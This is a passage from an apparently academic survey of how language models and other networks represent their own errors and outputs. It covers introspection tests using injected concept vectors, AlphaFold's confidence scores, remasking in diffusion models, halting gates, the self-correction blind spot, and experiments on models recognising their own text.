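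The other weakness is that the vector may cause the report directly. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) uses the term "causal bypassing" for cases where an intervention produces a true report by a route that misses the state the report describes. A bread vector makes "bread" a likely word, so naming the right concept is weak evidence of introspection. Morris and Plunkett considered a model's claim to have detected an injection much safer, since the idea of bread is unrelated to the idea of being injected, but they later added that even this claim might not avoid the problem.

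A model might say it detects an injection only because the injection makes it less sure of "no". Lindsey tested for this by asking unrelated questions with obvious negative answers under injection, and saw no rise in "yes". *Introspection or entropy*, a critique based on 14 open models, points out that this control can miss a large shift. If the score for "yes" starts 10 below the score for "no" and an injection halves the gap, the probability of "yes" rises from about 0.005% to 0.7%, so the model still almost always answers "no". The critique therefore compares the scores themselves and subtracts the shift on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" from the shift on the detection question. The average difference across the models was about zero, though individual models varied widely in both directions.

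Another test in the critique reverses the question to whether the trial was a control. A model that had detected an injection should now move towards "no", whereas a general push towards "yes" would still move it towards "yes". A loss of confidence is harder to exclude because it moves every answer towards the middle, so the reversed question has to be compared with factual questions that the model initially answers with equal certainty.

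Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, use another control that follows the logic of the ablation test. They inject a vector into one model and ask it whether a different model has received an injection. At many layers of one large model, it answered "yes" about the other model as often as about itself, which counts against self-knowledge at those layers. They base their positive conclusions on the layers where the two rates differed.

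In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) changed the timing by injecting the vector only while the model processed a fixed first exchange, then removing it before asking about that exchange. The vector could no longer influence the answer directly, so any effect had to come through the cached state, as in the second row of the 17 × 6 example. Lederman and Mahowald object that the vector's effects may persist in the cache without the model recognising them, much as a mention of bread in the prompt makes the word more likely later. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their evidence doesn't rule this out.

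Asking a model where a concept was injected avoids much of the difficulty. Zou and colleagues put ten labelled words in a prompt, inject a concept at one of them, and ask the model which word it was, if any. They score only the first token of the reply. A vector for "bread" contains nothing that favours "6" over "3", and shuffling the labels stops the model from relying on a fixed link between position and label. All three models they tested located injections well above the 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell below chance when they injected random vectors of the same size, so the size of the disturbance alone wasn't enough for the models to locate it.

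## Estimating the errors in one's own output

A network that revises its output needs a way to decide what to change. It can check the draft, for example by redoing 17 × 6, or it can use information about its own errors. If it has information that it gets 30% of its multiplications wrong, it could recheck all of them, even those that look right. Redoing a multiplication works equally well on anyone's answers, but the 30% error rate would be far too high for a pocket calculator's.

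Researchers have built both sorts of signal into networks, and the training method doesn't always make it obvious which sort they have built.

### A confidence score for each part of a protein

Along with each structure, AlphaFold outputs a confidence score from 0 to 100 for every amino acid in the chain. The score is an estimate of lDDT, which measures how well the predicted distances from that amino acid to its neighbours match the real ones. During training the real structure is available, so the program can calculate lDDT for each structure the network produces. A small extra network, the confidence head, learns to predict the result.

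The head is therefore trained to predict AlphaFold's own accuracy. It reads the internal vectors from which AlphaFold computes the structure, not the finished coordinates, so information about AlphaFold's state can reach the score without passing through the output. Jumper and colleagues found that the score reliably predicted how accurate each structure was.

People use AlphaFold's confidence score to decide which regions of a structure to trust, and the software uses it to choose among predictions from several trained versions of the network. Recycling, which refines a draft structure by passing it through the network again, doesn't use the score, so the network processes a region that scores 30 in the same way as one that scores 95.

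AlphaFold's confidence score meets the conditions of information and use, since reporting errors is one of the uses that count. Whether it meets the tracking condition is less certain. The score changes from protein to protein as the errors do, but the confidence head learned from one particular set of weights. If someone damaged a layer of AlphaFold, the score would fall only if the damage made the internal vectors resemble those for proteins that AlphaFold normally gets wrong. The confidence head is a self-model in the same modest sense as a fuel gauge, which will misread if someone moves its float to a tank of a different shape.

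### Blanking out doubtful words

A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills in a few at a time, usually those where it gives some token a high probability. In the standard version, it can't change a token once it has filled it in. The network is trained only to fill blanks in genuine text, so it isn't trained to find its own mistakes.

One remedy is to hide a token and have the network predict it again. A method called WINO gives the network an extra blank for each position in the current block and prevents that blank from attending to the token already there. If the network gives the existing token a low probability, WINO turns it back into a blank (re-masks it), and the network fills it in later with more context.

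*Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Frković, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared WINO and two similar methods with a program that never takes a token back, using models of 7 and 8 billion weights on four tests of maths and coding. When the models wrote in blocks of 32 tokens, a common setting, WINO raised the best accuracy by only about half a percentage point. With blocks of 128, it gained about 1.4 points, but the simpler program still did better with short blocks.

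Frković and colleagues found that WINO's probabilities closely matched those from properly hiding one token at a time, but when the network filled the new blanks, it mostly put the same tokens back. WINO helped more, by about 3.2 points, when a learned rule chose partly at random which blanks to fill. A network that fills a blank too early can correct it once it has more context, but if the error comes from what it learned in training, it will probably fill the blank with the same token again.

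WINO's score depends only on the text, so a token gets the same score whether the network or someone else wrote it. Like the error in Newton's method, this score meets the conditions for a self-model only in a very weak sense.

Training a separate head looks more promising. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction*, define the quality of the token at position i of a text y as

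q_i(y) = p(x_i = y_i | y with position i blanked)

which is the chance that genuine text would have that token there, given everything around it. In "she peeled a orange", the "a" scores low. A perfectly good token can also score low if many others would fit.

Their method, PRISM, blanks some positions in a genuine text and has the network fill one of them in. It records a 1 if the network's token matches the original and a 0 if it doesn't, and the head learns to predict that record from the filled-in text. The head therefore learns how often genuine texts have that token in that context, which is not quite the same as the network's own error rate, which AlphaFold's head learns. If genuine texts have "hot" 70% of the time in a certain context and "cold" 30%, then "hot" has a 70% chance of matching the original whenever the network fills it in. The best score for "hot" is thus 0.7, whether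 the network chooses it half the time or nine times in ten. The network's choices affect how often the head is trained on each word, but not the correct score. Kim and colleagues can therefore prove that, with unlimited data, the head learns the correct quality even if the network's own predictions are poor.

PRISM can also fill in several blanks at once. The best score then depends partly on which mistakes the network tends to make, because the head can't distinguish genuine neighbouring tokens from ones the network filled in. If the network often writes "cold" by mistake, for example, a nearby "cold" is weaker evidence about the rest of the sentence. The score is therefore mostly a judgement of the draft, but it also contains a small amount of information about the network itself.

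With less than 500 hours of processor time, the method enabled LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, to find and re-mask poor tokens, and it beat the alternatives on two coding tests. *Don't Settle Too Early* (2025) reports that the trained confidence scores of a related model, RemeDi, were also a reliable guide to the quality of each token.

However, a detector can learn from the wrong errors. LLaDA2.1 overwrites visible tokens that it now rates as doubtful. According to Yao (2026), in *Targeted Remasking*, it learned to do this from texts with random substitutions, whereas its own mistakes are systematic. Training on random errors gives a network little information about the errors it actually makes. Yao instead turns the suspect token back into a blank, the kind of input the network was trained on. *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) describes several rules for choosing suspects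 without a model of the network's errors, such as blanking a token whose probability is low or has dropped since the previous pass.

### Deciding when to stop

A looped transformer can save time by stopping before its last loop. Some have a halting gate, a small component that reads the hidden state after each loop t and outputs e_t, the probability of stopping there if the network hasn't already stopped. The probability of stopping at exactly loop t is

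q_t = e_t (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − e_{t−1})

If e₁ = 0.2 and e₂ = 0.5, then q₁ = 0.2 and q₂ = 0.4. The program stops when the running total of the q values passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, it stops after the second loop, when the total is 0.6.

Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, explain how such gates learn. The main part of the training loss is

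L = Σ q_t ℓ_t

where ℓ_t is the error of the answer the network would give after loop t. (A second term keeps the gate from straying too far from a preset distribution.) The gate can reduce L by favouring loops with small errors. But the rest of the network can also reduce it, by improving its answers at the loops where the gate tends to stop. The gate therefore helps to shape the very errors it is estimating.

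Ouro is a family of looped language models with up to four loops. Its second stage of training freezes the rest of the network and trains the gate on how much one more loop would reduce the error. That reduction depends on Ouro in particular, since a different network with the same provisional answer might not improve it with another loop. A gate that learned to predict the reduction would carry information about the network's own disposition and use it to regulate the network. As with AlphaFold's head, the gate would track this disposition only while the weights stayed roughly as they were in training.

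The gates are not clearly better than much simpler rules. Popescu and colleagues trained looped transformers on arithmetic expressions, with and without gates. Those without a gate stopped as soon as the top answer was far enough ahead of the next. In the setting that worked best, they needed 1.38 loops on average to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 2.80 or 3.58 for networks with a gate, depending on the gate's design. Gates did much better when Popescu and colleagues trained the network first, froze it, and then trained the gate, so the weakness seems to come from training the two together. Even then, a gate trained to predict the benefit of another loop tended to stop later and did no better than one trained directly on the errors.

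In twelve comparisons on the released Ouro models, Popescu and colleagues found that a simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five and used fewer loops in seven. A gate may well contain a model of the network's errors, but the spread of the network's current predictions is often about as useful for deciding when to stop.

### Why rechecking can make things worse

A chat model normally has no separate component that flags errors in its answers, so to correct itself, it has to start writing a correction. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding that language models couldn't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made their answers worse by trying.

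It is easy to see how this can happen. Suppose a model is right with probability a, and that rechecking fixes a fraction c of its wrong answers but spoils a fraction s of its right ones. Its accuracy afterwards is

a′ = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

If a model starts at 90% accuracy, then fixes half its wrong answers and spoils 6% of its right ones when it revises, it ends at 89.6%. A good estimate of which answers were wrong would let it recheck only those.

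The 2023 result comes from models that developers had not yet trained extensively to reason at length. It also doesn't show whether those models lacked the knowledge to correct their errors or had it but didn't use it.

### Self-Correction Bench in detail

Tsui designed Self-Correction Bench to separate these two explanations. If a model corrects an error in a user's message but not the same error in its own turn, it can't be for lack of knowledge. The benchmark has three sets of problems:

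- 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as which letter comes after A
- 1,313 school maths problems, with a mistake that GPT-4.1 inserted into the solution
- 448 harder maths problems, with mistakes that language models had really made

Tsui had another model judge whether the 14 open models reached the right answer. He also tried adding a single word after the error in the model's own turn. These are the average percentages of right answers:

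| Where the error was, and what followed it | Trivial questions | School maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |
| Model's own turn | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Own turn, then "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
| Own turn, then "But" | 92.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Own turn, then "However" | 89.7 | 60.2 | 43.8 |

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot of 64.5% by 89.3%. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B with its reasoning switched off corrected 0.4%. The blind spot also appeared outside maths, averaging 62.8% on logic and object-tracking problems. Two closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

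The results with "Wait" show that the models could often correct the error, but not that they had detected it. Tsui added the word, and because every problem in the benchmark contains an error, a model that treated every answer as wrong would do as well as one that could distinguish wrong answers from right ones. The two conditions also differ in whether the model has to keep writing. It must reply to a user's message, but after "The answer is 3" in its own turn it can stop, as it does in Tsui's example, unless "Wait" is added.

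Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in a user's message. The models caught only between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. These errors came from problems that were hard for the models, so the models may have been unable to find the right answers. Still, the figures suggest that moving errors to a user's message helps a model catch its real errors much less than planted ones. Diffusion models have a similar difficulty when they refill a blank with the same wrong token, since a network that checks its own work uses the same weights that produced the mistake.

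### Training data as the cause

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples that developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. He counted words such as "Wait", "But" and "However", which often introduce a correction. In five ordinary collections of examples, the typical answer contained none. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Training examples include many replies to mistaken users, but they rarely show an assistant making a mistake and then fixing it, because people prefer polished answers.

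Counting words shows only a correlation, so Tsui also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections. Its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On the school maths problems, it now reached the right answer after 36.3% of the errors in its own turn, up from 1.9%. More than 98% of the examples weren't about maths, so the model had probably learned a general habit of going back over its answer rather than better arithmetic.

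"Wait" seems to work differently from changing the role label. It greatly increased the number of corrections but hardly moved the activations along the role direction described earlier. Tsui suggests that models learn from their original training text that a word like "Wait" usually precedes a second look.

### The spectral account

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a rival explanation, based on how errors grow inside the network. They treat an error as a small change to the hidden state h. At each step t, a matrix J_t describes how a small change in the previous state affects the current one, and multiplying these matrices gives the effect over the whole text:

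F = J_T … J₂ J₁

The spectral radius of F, written ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. It is roughly the factor by which a change would grow each time F acted on it. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ ≥ 1. The error then never fades, and it shifts the model's predictions so much that the wrong continuation seems at least as likely as the right one. A word such as "Wait" triggers a correction if κ, the relative size of the change it makes to the hidden state, satisfies

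κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

The reported ρ was 1.31 and 1.22 for two ordinary models, which had blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5%. Two reasoning models had lower ρ, at 0.81 and 0.74, and smaller blind spots, at 9.8% and 7.4%.

This account is seriously flawed because it explains a difference that wasn't in Tsui's experiment. It treats a model's own error as a disturbance in the hidden state and a user's error as a token in the input, but Tsui planted both errors as tokens.

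The formula for "Wait" doesn't fit either. With ρ = 1.31 the threshold is −0.13, so any word should trigger a correction. Petrova and Vejsiu use ρ = 0.95 to explain Tsui's result, but by their own theorem there is no blind spot to remove at that value. In their proof, they also derive that κ must be below the threshold and then conclude that it must be above it.

The reported numbers are inconsistent too. One table gives an average blind spot of 64.5% for the four models, which is exactly Tsui's average for his fourteen, but the four individual figures in another table average 35.7%. Petrova and Vejsiu also class one of the reasoning models, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, as a product of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. But DeepSeek trained its distilled models to imitate written reasoning. Tsui's explanation would predict the small blind spots of these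 distilled models, and it is much better supported than Petrova and Vejsiu's.

### Errors that lead to more errors

An error that stays in the context can also affect later answers. If a model had the same chance p of getting each step right, the number of steps before its chance of a perfect record fell to one half would be

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

If a model gets each step right with a constant probability of 0.99, its chance of a perfect record falls below one half after 69 steps. In the running-total test by Sinha and colleagues, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, yet its chance of a perfect record fell below one half within 15 turns. Its accuracy per step must therefore have fallen during the task.

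The decline comes partly from the length of the context and partly from the effect described earlier, in which errors in the history lead to more errors. Length mattered little for models with more than 200 billion weights, which were almost perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct. Removing earlier turns from the context helped, while asking models to verify their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

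These models made more mistakes after a run of mistakes, which should have made them check more carefully if they had used the history as information about their own reliability. The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of the same sizes and found that they could maintain a written counter that went up by one each time, even where they got the running total wrong.

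Reasoning before answering, which protected Qwen3 models from planted errors, also reduces the blind spot. Tsui found little or no blind spot in reasoning models, and in some cases he could compare the same weights with reasoning on and off. With reasoning off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer after 11.7% of the errors in its own turn. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, and turning reasoning on instead raised it to 84.3%.

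Stronger models don't necessarily correct a larger share of their own errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Li, who found that weaker models corrected theirs at a higher rate. Stronger models make fewer easy mistakes, so their remaining errors are harder to fix.

### Authorship, position or label

Tsui's comparison changed both the error's position and its role label. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In some trials they also added an exact copy of the claim, labelled as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory.

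In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems each, at least one of these labels significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim. The significant increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. To test whether the extra copy helped simply by drawing attention to the claim, Chen and colleagues also put a copy in the same place but labelled it as the model's own reasoning. The rate rose by only 6.7 points, which could easily be chance, so the label mattered even with the position fixed.

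They then changed the packaging of the copy in steps for one model, Qwen2.5-72B:

| How the wrong claim reappeared | How often the model explicitly rejected it |
|---|---|
| It didn't | 16.7% |
| In square brackets | 33.3% |
| After the word "NOTE" | 36.7% |
| Inside a tag that named no role | 40.0% |
| As a memory in a system message | 70.0% |

Setting the claim apart from the surrounding text accounts for up to 23 points of the increase, and the label for the other 30.

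Chen and colleagues counted only explicit rejections, but the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake, so the labels made little difference to the final answers in this experiment. In a separate test, however, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim from its own reasoning 83.3% of the time and the same claim from an outside source at most 3.3% of the time. These results are hard to reconcile, so it isn't clear how much the label affects accuracy. The effect is weaker in reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 rejected the claim in every trial, whatever its label.

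The blind spot doesn't depend on who wrote the error, since the experimenters planted the errors in both studies. Position may contribute, because a model in the middle of its own turn can carry on or stop, but the role label has a large effect even when the position is the same. A model with this blind spot has learned how text with a certain label usually continues, so it would treat anyone's error the same way under that label.

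Authorship could still matter indirectly, because a model's errors tend to be ones that its weights make likely. *Cross-Context Review* recommends having a model review its work in a fresh session, where it receives the draft as it would someone else's text. That should help with errors the model can already recognise, but it won't help much with those that come from the weights, since the reviewer has the same weights.

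## Recognising one's own text

The weights that make a model's own mistakes hard for it to spot also make its ordinary writing easy for it to predict. A model could use this predictability to recognise its own text, or it could react to predictable text without representing an author.

### Entropy and surprise

In the 17 × 6 example, the model gave "112" a probability of 0.5 and "102" a probability of 0.4. Suppose "92" had the remaining 0.1. Surprise, S = −ln p, is then 0.69 for "112", 0.92 for "102" and 2.30 for "92". Entropy is the average surprise, weighted by the probabilities:

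H = −Σ p ln p = 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.4 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.94

Surprise and entropy are both measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Surprise describes one token after it appears, and entropy describes the whole prediction beforehand. If the model had been 99% sure of "102", with the other 1% on "112", the entropy would have been only 0.06. Swapping the two probabilities would give the same entropy, because entropy measures confidence, not accuracy.

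### Five models read one another's answers

Asvin G. and Lindsey used entropy to test whether models react differently to their own text. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages. The second figure is about the uncertainty of an even choice between six tokens. But web pages also differ from chat answers in subject, style and format, so this gap is only weak evidence that authorship affects entropy.

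In the next, much better comparison, five instruct models (models trained to follow instructions) answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. Each model then read all five sets of answers, and the experimenters recorded the entropy of its prediction at every position. Each model's average entropy was lowest on its own answers. This result depends on the match between reader and writer, because if Llama's answers, for instance, had simply been the most predictable, all five models would have had their lowest entropy on those.

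For Llama, the gap was largest when the answers appeared in the assistant's turn, but it remained when they appeared in a user's message or with no chat formatting. The base version of Llama, which wasn't trained as an assistant, showed no such gap on the same texts.

The gap also grew with model size, from essentially none in models with about 2 billion weights to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. Each of the four size classes had only two or three models, and they came from different developers, so size wasn't the only thing that varied.

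Asvin G. and Lindsey used four checkpoints of OLMo-3, a model with 32 billion weights, to find when the effect appears in training. After the base stage, the model learned to imitate example dialogues (SFT), then to favour the better of two answers (DPO), and finally to produce answers that a program can verify (RLVR).

| Stage | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
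| Base | No clear difference from other models' text | No clear difference |
| After SFT | Lower entropy than on other models' text | Higher entropy |
| After DPO | Lower | Lower |
| After RLVR | Lower, by slightly more | Lower, by clearly more |

SFT and DPO can both use text from other sources, so a model doesn't need to practise on its own outputs to acquire the effect. This surprised Asvin G. and Lindsey, who had argued that a model producing its own responses could benefit from recognising them. They suggest that training makes the model more confident in the assistant's turn, which makes the tokens there less surprising, and that this low surprise further increases its confidence.

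They also told models to write as a pirate or a scientist. When all five models had the same persona, each still had its lowest entropy on its own text. Llama also wrote under eight personas and read the results under each of them. Its entropy was lowest when the reading persona matched the writing persona, and lowest of all when both were the default assistant.

### From surprise to confidence

If low surprise makes a model more confident, the effect should show up one token at a time. Asvin G. and Lindsey kept a context fixed, appended a single token, and measured how the entropy changed from H to H′. They repeated this with tokens ranging from the model's first choice to unlikely ones. The results roughly followed a straight line:

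(H′ − H)/H ≈ a (S − H)/H + β

The fraction on the right is the relative excess surprise, or how much more surprising the token was than the model expected on average. The sensitivity a was similar for the base model on web text and for the instruct model both on web text and in a chat. The constant β was near zero on web text but strongly negative in the chat, where entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

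Here is what the formula gives for the 17 × 6 example, with invented values of a = 0.2 and β = 0 or −0.4:

| Token drawn | Surprise | Relative excess surprise | Change in entropy if β = 0 | Change in entropy if β = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "112" | 0.69 | −0.27 | −5% | −45% |
| "102" | 0.92 | −0.03 | −1% | −41% |
| "92" | 2.30 | +1.44 | +29% | −11% |

Asvin G. and Lindsey took the chat measurements where the answer begins, so the negative β may partly reflect how answers open rather than chat in general.

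The link between surprise and entropy doesn't come from training as an assistant. When the base model wrote at a low temperature, its tokens were less surprising than its predictions implied, and its entropy fell as the text went on. At the ordinary temperature, its entropy stayed about level.

The steering experiment mentioned earlier shows that the network's internal representation of surprise helps cause the change. Asvin G. and Lindsey grouped Llama's activations by the surprise of the latest token and averaged each group, which gave a series of points from low surprise to high. Steering towards the low end reduced the entropy of the next prediction and steering towards the high end increased it, in each case by roughly the difference in surprise.

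The experimenters found a similar series of points for entropy, but steering along it across a range of 0.93 nats moved the output entropy by only 0.04 in chats and 0.06 on web text. The network's activations therefore contain information about its own entropy that seems to have little effect on that entropy. This is another case where decoding a quantity doesn't show that the network uses it. The comparison with surprise isn't exact, because the experimenters steered surprise across more layers than entropy.

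### Familiarity without an author

Surprise could explain much of the five-model result. When a model samples text at the ordinary temperature, its excess surprise at that text averages zero. Another writer's tokens will usually be more surprising than the model expects, which by the formula raises its entropy. This can happen without the model representing an author. By the same-text argument, the model could react only to features of the text that correlate with authorship, not to authorship itself.

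The persona results support this reading. The same weights wrote all eight of Llama's sets of answers. If the network treated everything it had written as its own, it should have treated the pirate persona's answers that way when it read them while acting as the default assistant. Instead, changing the persona raised the entropy. The entropy depended on how closely the text matched what the model would write under its current instructions.

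As argued earlier, a signal of how well text fits a model's predictions can be a modest self-model even if it doesn't identify an author. Surprise meets the information condition, and the steering showed that it meets the use condition. The evidence that it meets the tracking condition is indirect. Surprise should change whenever the model's predictions do, but Asvin G. and Lindsey didn't test this by retraining a model to expect different words and checking whether the same activations changed accordingly.

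One of their results suggests that the network may register more than the amount of surprise. They had the same instruct model read chats in the same format, with the assistant's turns either its own or replaced by those of a much smaller model. The directions along which its activations represented entropy and surprise were almost unrelated in the two cases. If the network registered only the amount of surprise, these directions should have been similar. However, a model with 3 billion weights also writes differently from one with 70 billion, so the network may have been responding to style or quality.

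A better test would compare the model's own text with another writer's text that has the same average surprise for the model. If the entropy gap disappeared, surprise would be enough to explain it. A memorised speech would also be a useful test.

Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret their results as a shift from "simulation", in which a model predicts a character from outside, to "enaction", in which it treats the character's words as its own actions. The entropy results are consistent with this, but they would also be consistent with a model that had only become very familiar with one style. They say they don't know how the model distinguishes its own text from other text, but suspect that it combines clues from style, character and its earlier intentions. They also don't know how surprise changes entropy. Their prompts were simple, some of the experiments used only Llama, and all the models were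 well behind the strongest available. They didn't test agents, whose own text is mixed with files and the output of other programs.

### Asking a model whether it wrote something

A change in entropy is an implicit reaction. Explicit recognition means the model answers correctly when asked whether a text is its own.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked three models to pick their own news summary from a pair, where the other was by a person or a different model. GPT-4 picked its own 73.5% of the time. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% accuracy after training on 500 examples. Before that training, Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by people. All three models did worse when they saw one summary at a time. Panickssery and colleagues use "self" only to mean the model that produced the text, and don't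 claim that models represent themselves.

A model can pick its own text from a pair by using a cue such as length, without recognising the text as its own. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, tested this with short computer programs. GPT-5 picked its own program over one by Grok 4 Fast 81.9% of the time, but a rule that always picked the longer program would have been right 97.5% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the shortest programs, was right only about 30% of the time against every opponent. Across 14 pairings of models, accuracy correlated strongly (0.93) with how often the model's own program was the longer one.

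Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments and type labels and replaced variable names with standard ones. Ten of the twelve results they retested fell to chance, and the other two tracked a remaining difference in length. A classifier trained on the programs could still identify the author in most pairs, so the models weren't using all the available evidence. A simple rule and a small classifier both did better than the models, which counts against the models having privileged information under the outsider test described earlier.

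Quality misleads models much as length does. Lindsey cites a study by Davidson and colleagues in which models picked the answer they judged best, whoever had written it. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in a much larger set of models. A model tended to recognise its own text easily when it was paired with a weaker writer's, and to score below chance when it was paired with a stronger writer's. When the researchers asked which text was better instead of which was the model's own, the results were closely related to the recognition results.

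They also found that text quality doesn't seem to explain all of the models' ability to recognise their own text. They used a public ranking of models to estimate how accurately each would tell its own text from that of an equally strong writer. When pairs of texts appeared in a user's message, the estimate was above 50% for 21 of 23 models, and clearly so for 17. When single texts appeared in the assistant's turn, all the estimates were close to chance. Writers of equal overall strength can still differ in quality on a particular task, so quality may account for part of the remaining advantage.

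### Yes, no and "not me"

When a model sees one text at a time, its score depends on how readily it answers "yes" as well as on how well it distinguishes the texts. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models whether they had written each of 1,000 texts, 100 by each model. Always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time, but the models averaged 82.1% on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on texts of about 500. When asked to name the author from a list of all ten, they were right just over 10% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Between 94.0% and 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, though these models had written only 40% of the texts.

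The models' written reasoning suggests that some of these failures had little to do with style. GPT-5 once ruled out GPT-5 as the author, reasoning that GPT-5 hadn't been released yet. A model might recognise its own way of writing and still not connect it with its name.

Balanced accuracy averages how often a model is right about its own texts and how often it is right about texts by others, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. By this measure, Barkhordar and Thapa's models scored between 49% and 58% on single programs.

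A model's confidence ratings can also contain useful information that is missing from its yes-or-no answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports a pilot study in which GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote short chat messages in German, many of them in imitation of a particular student. When the models later judged their own messages, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% as written by AI, and Opus at most 14%. Yet Opus's confidence ratings separated AI messages from human ones fairly well, scoring between 0.69 and 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so its threshold for answering "AI" was apparently far too high.

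Laubrock then applied probes to the activations of six open models. The probes separated human from AI text well, but the models' answers didn't, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Training one model on 2,000 correctly labelled news texts improved its answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages. The model seems to have learned to use a feature that indicates one kind of author in news writing and the other in chats.

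*AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, describes self-recognition in two ways that are hard to combine. The first is "amnesic authorship attribution", so called because the model relies on regularities in the text and has no memory of writing it. The second is a "minimal self-model of authorship". The first description fits the evidence better. Someone can learn to recognise Hemingway's sentences without a self-model, and a network could learn its own style in the same way. To count as a self-model, that knowledge would also have to change when the network's style changed.

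### A direction for "self"

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, looked for the part of a network that produces its answers about whether it wrote a text. They first trimmed all texts to the same length, because the model's own texts were often longer. The model could still distinguish its writing from people's, but lost most of its ability to distinguish its writing from other models'. The base version couldn't recognise its own text.

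The chat model didn't seem to use surprise to recognise its own text. In one collection of texts, the model's own continuations were less surprising to it than the human ones in 99% of pairs, so judging by surprise would have been nearly perfect. But when it saw the texts one at a time, it gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the human one in only 65.8% of pairs. Asvin G. and Lindsey later found that explicit reports of a prefill didn't depend on the surprise directions either, so a model's implicit reaction and its explicit answer can come from different processes.

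Ackerman and Panickssery then took 290 pairs of texts that the model had judged correctly and averaged the difference in activations between its own texts and the human ones. They used the resulting vector in three ways:

- Adding it at the middle layers as the model answered made the model claim every text, whoever had written it. Subtracting it made the model deny every text.
- Removing it from the activations reduced the rate of claims from about 50% to under 30%, with no effect on unrelated questions.
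- Adding it only to the tokens of a text, and leaving the answer alone, made the model more likely to judge that text its own.

The model therefore uses this direction, perhaps among others, to answer questions about authorship. It is less clear what the direction represents. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, while those that activated it least were unpleasant or technical. It might represent how much a text sounds like an assistant, which would explain why the model had trouble telling its own text from that of other assistants.

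Steering also affected answers to open questions. When asked who had written a news report about election lawsuits, the steered model said that it had. The vector may represent "I wrote this" even if it responds mostly to an assistant's tone, since a model can attribute text to itself on poor evidence. The unrelated control questions can't settle this. Ackerman and Panickssery would need to remove the vector and ask whether another specific author had written the text. If accuracy fell as much on those questions as on questions about the model's own authorship, the vector would represent authorship or style in general.

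### The role label as evidence

In a chat, turn markers are much stronger evidence of who wrote a text than style is. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, put the same short descriptions in an assistant's, a user's or a system message (where developers put instructions). In 13 of 25 open models, the activations for the assistant's version were distinct from those for the other two. Seven of these also used the difference to answer who had written the message. For example, Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for the assistant's version and at most 0.07 for the others. No model without the internal difference could tell who had written the message.

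Li and colleagues then edited eight directions in each layer. When they replaced an assistant's message's values along these directions with those from the same text in a user's message, the rate of "you" fell to 7% or less in all six models they edited. The reverse edit made all six more likely to claim to have written a user's message, though sometimes only slightly.

The models used the same directions in a game that never mentioned authorship. One message said that its writer had thought of a secret number. If the message was in the assistant's turn, the model should wait for a guess, and otherwise it should make one. Several models did this, and where editing changed their behaviour, it changed as expected. This resembles the earlier example of a copy that keeps its own promises but not another copy's, because in both cases the attribution guides an action.

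Li and colleagues call this self-reference, but "label-based self-attribution" is more precise, since the models hadn't necessarily written any of the descriptions. The attribution can also depend on small formatting details. Qwen3.8-27B's chat format adds an empty reasoning block to the assistant's messages. Without that block, and with reasoning switched off, the model's probability of answering "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10.

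### When the label is wrong

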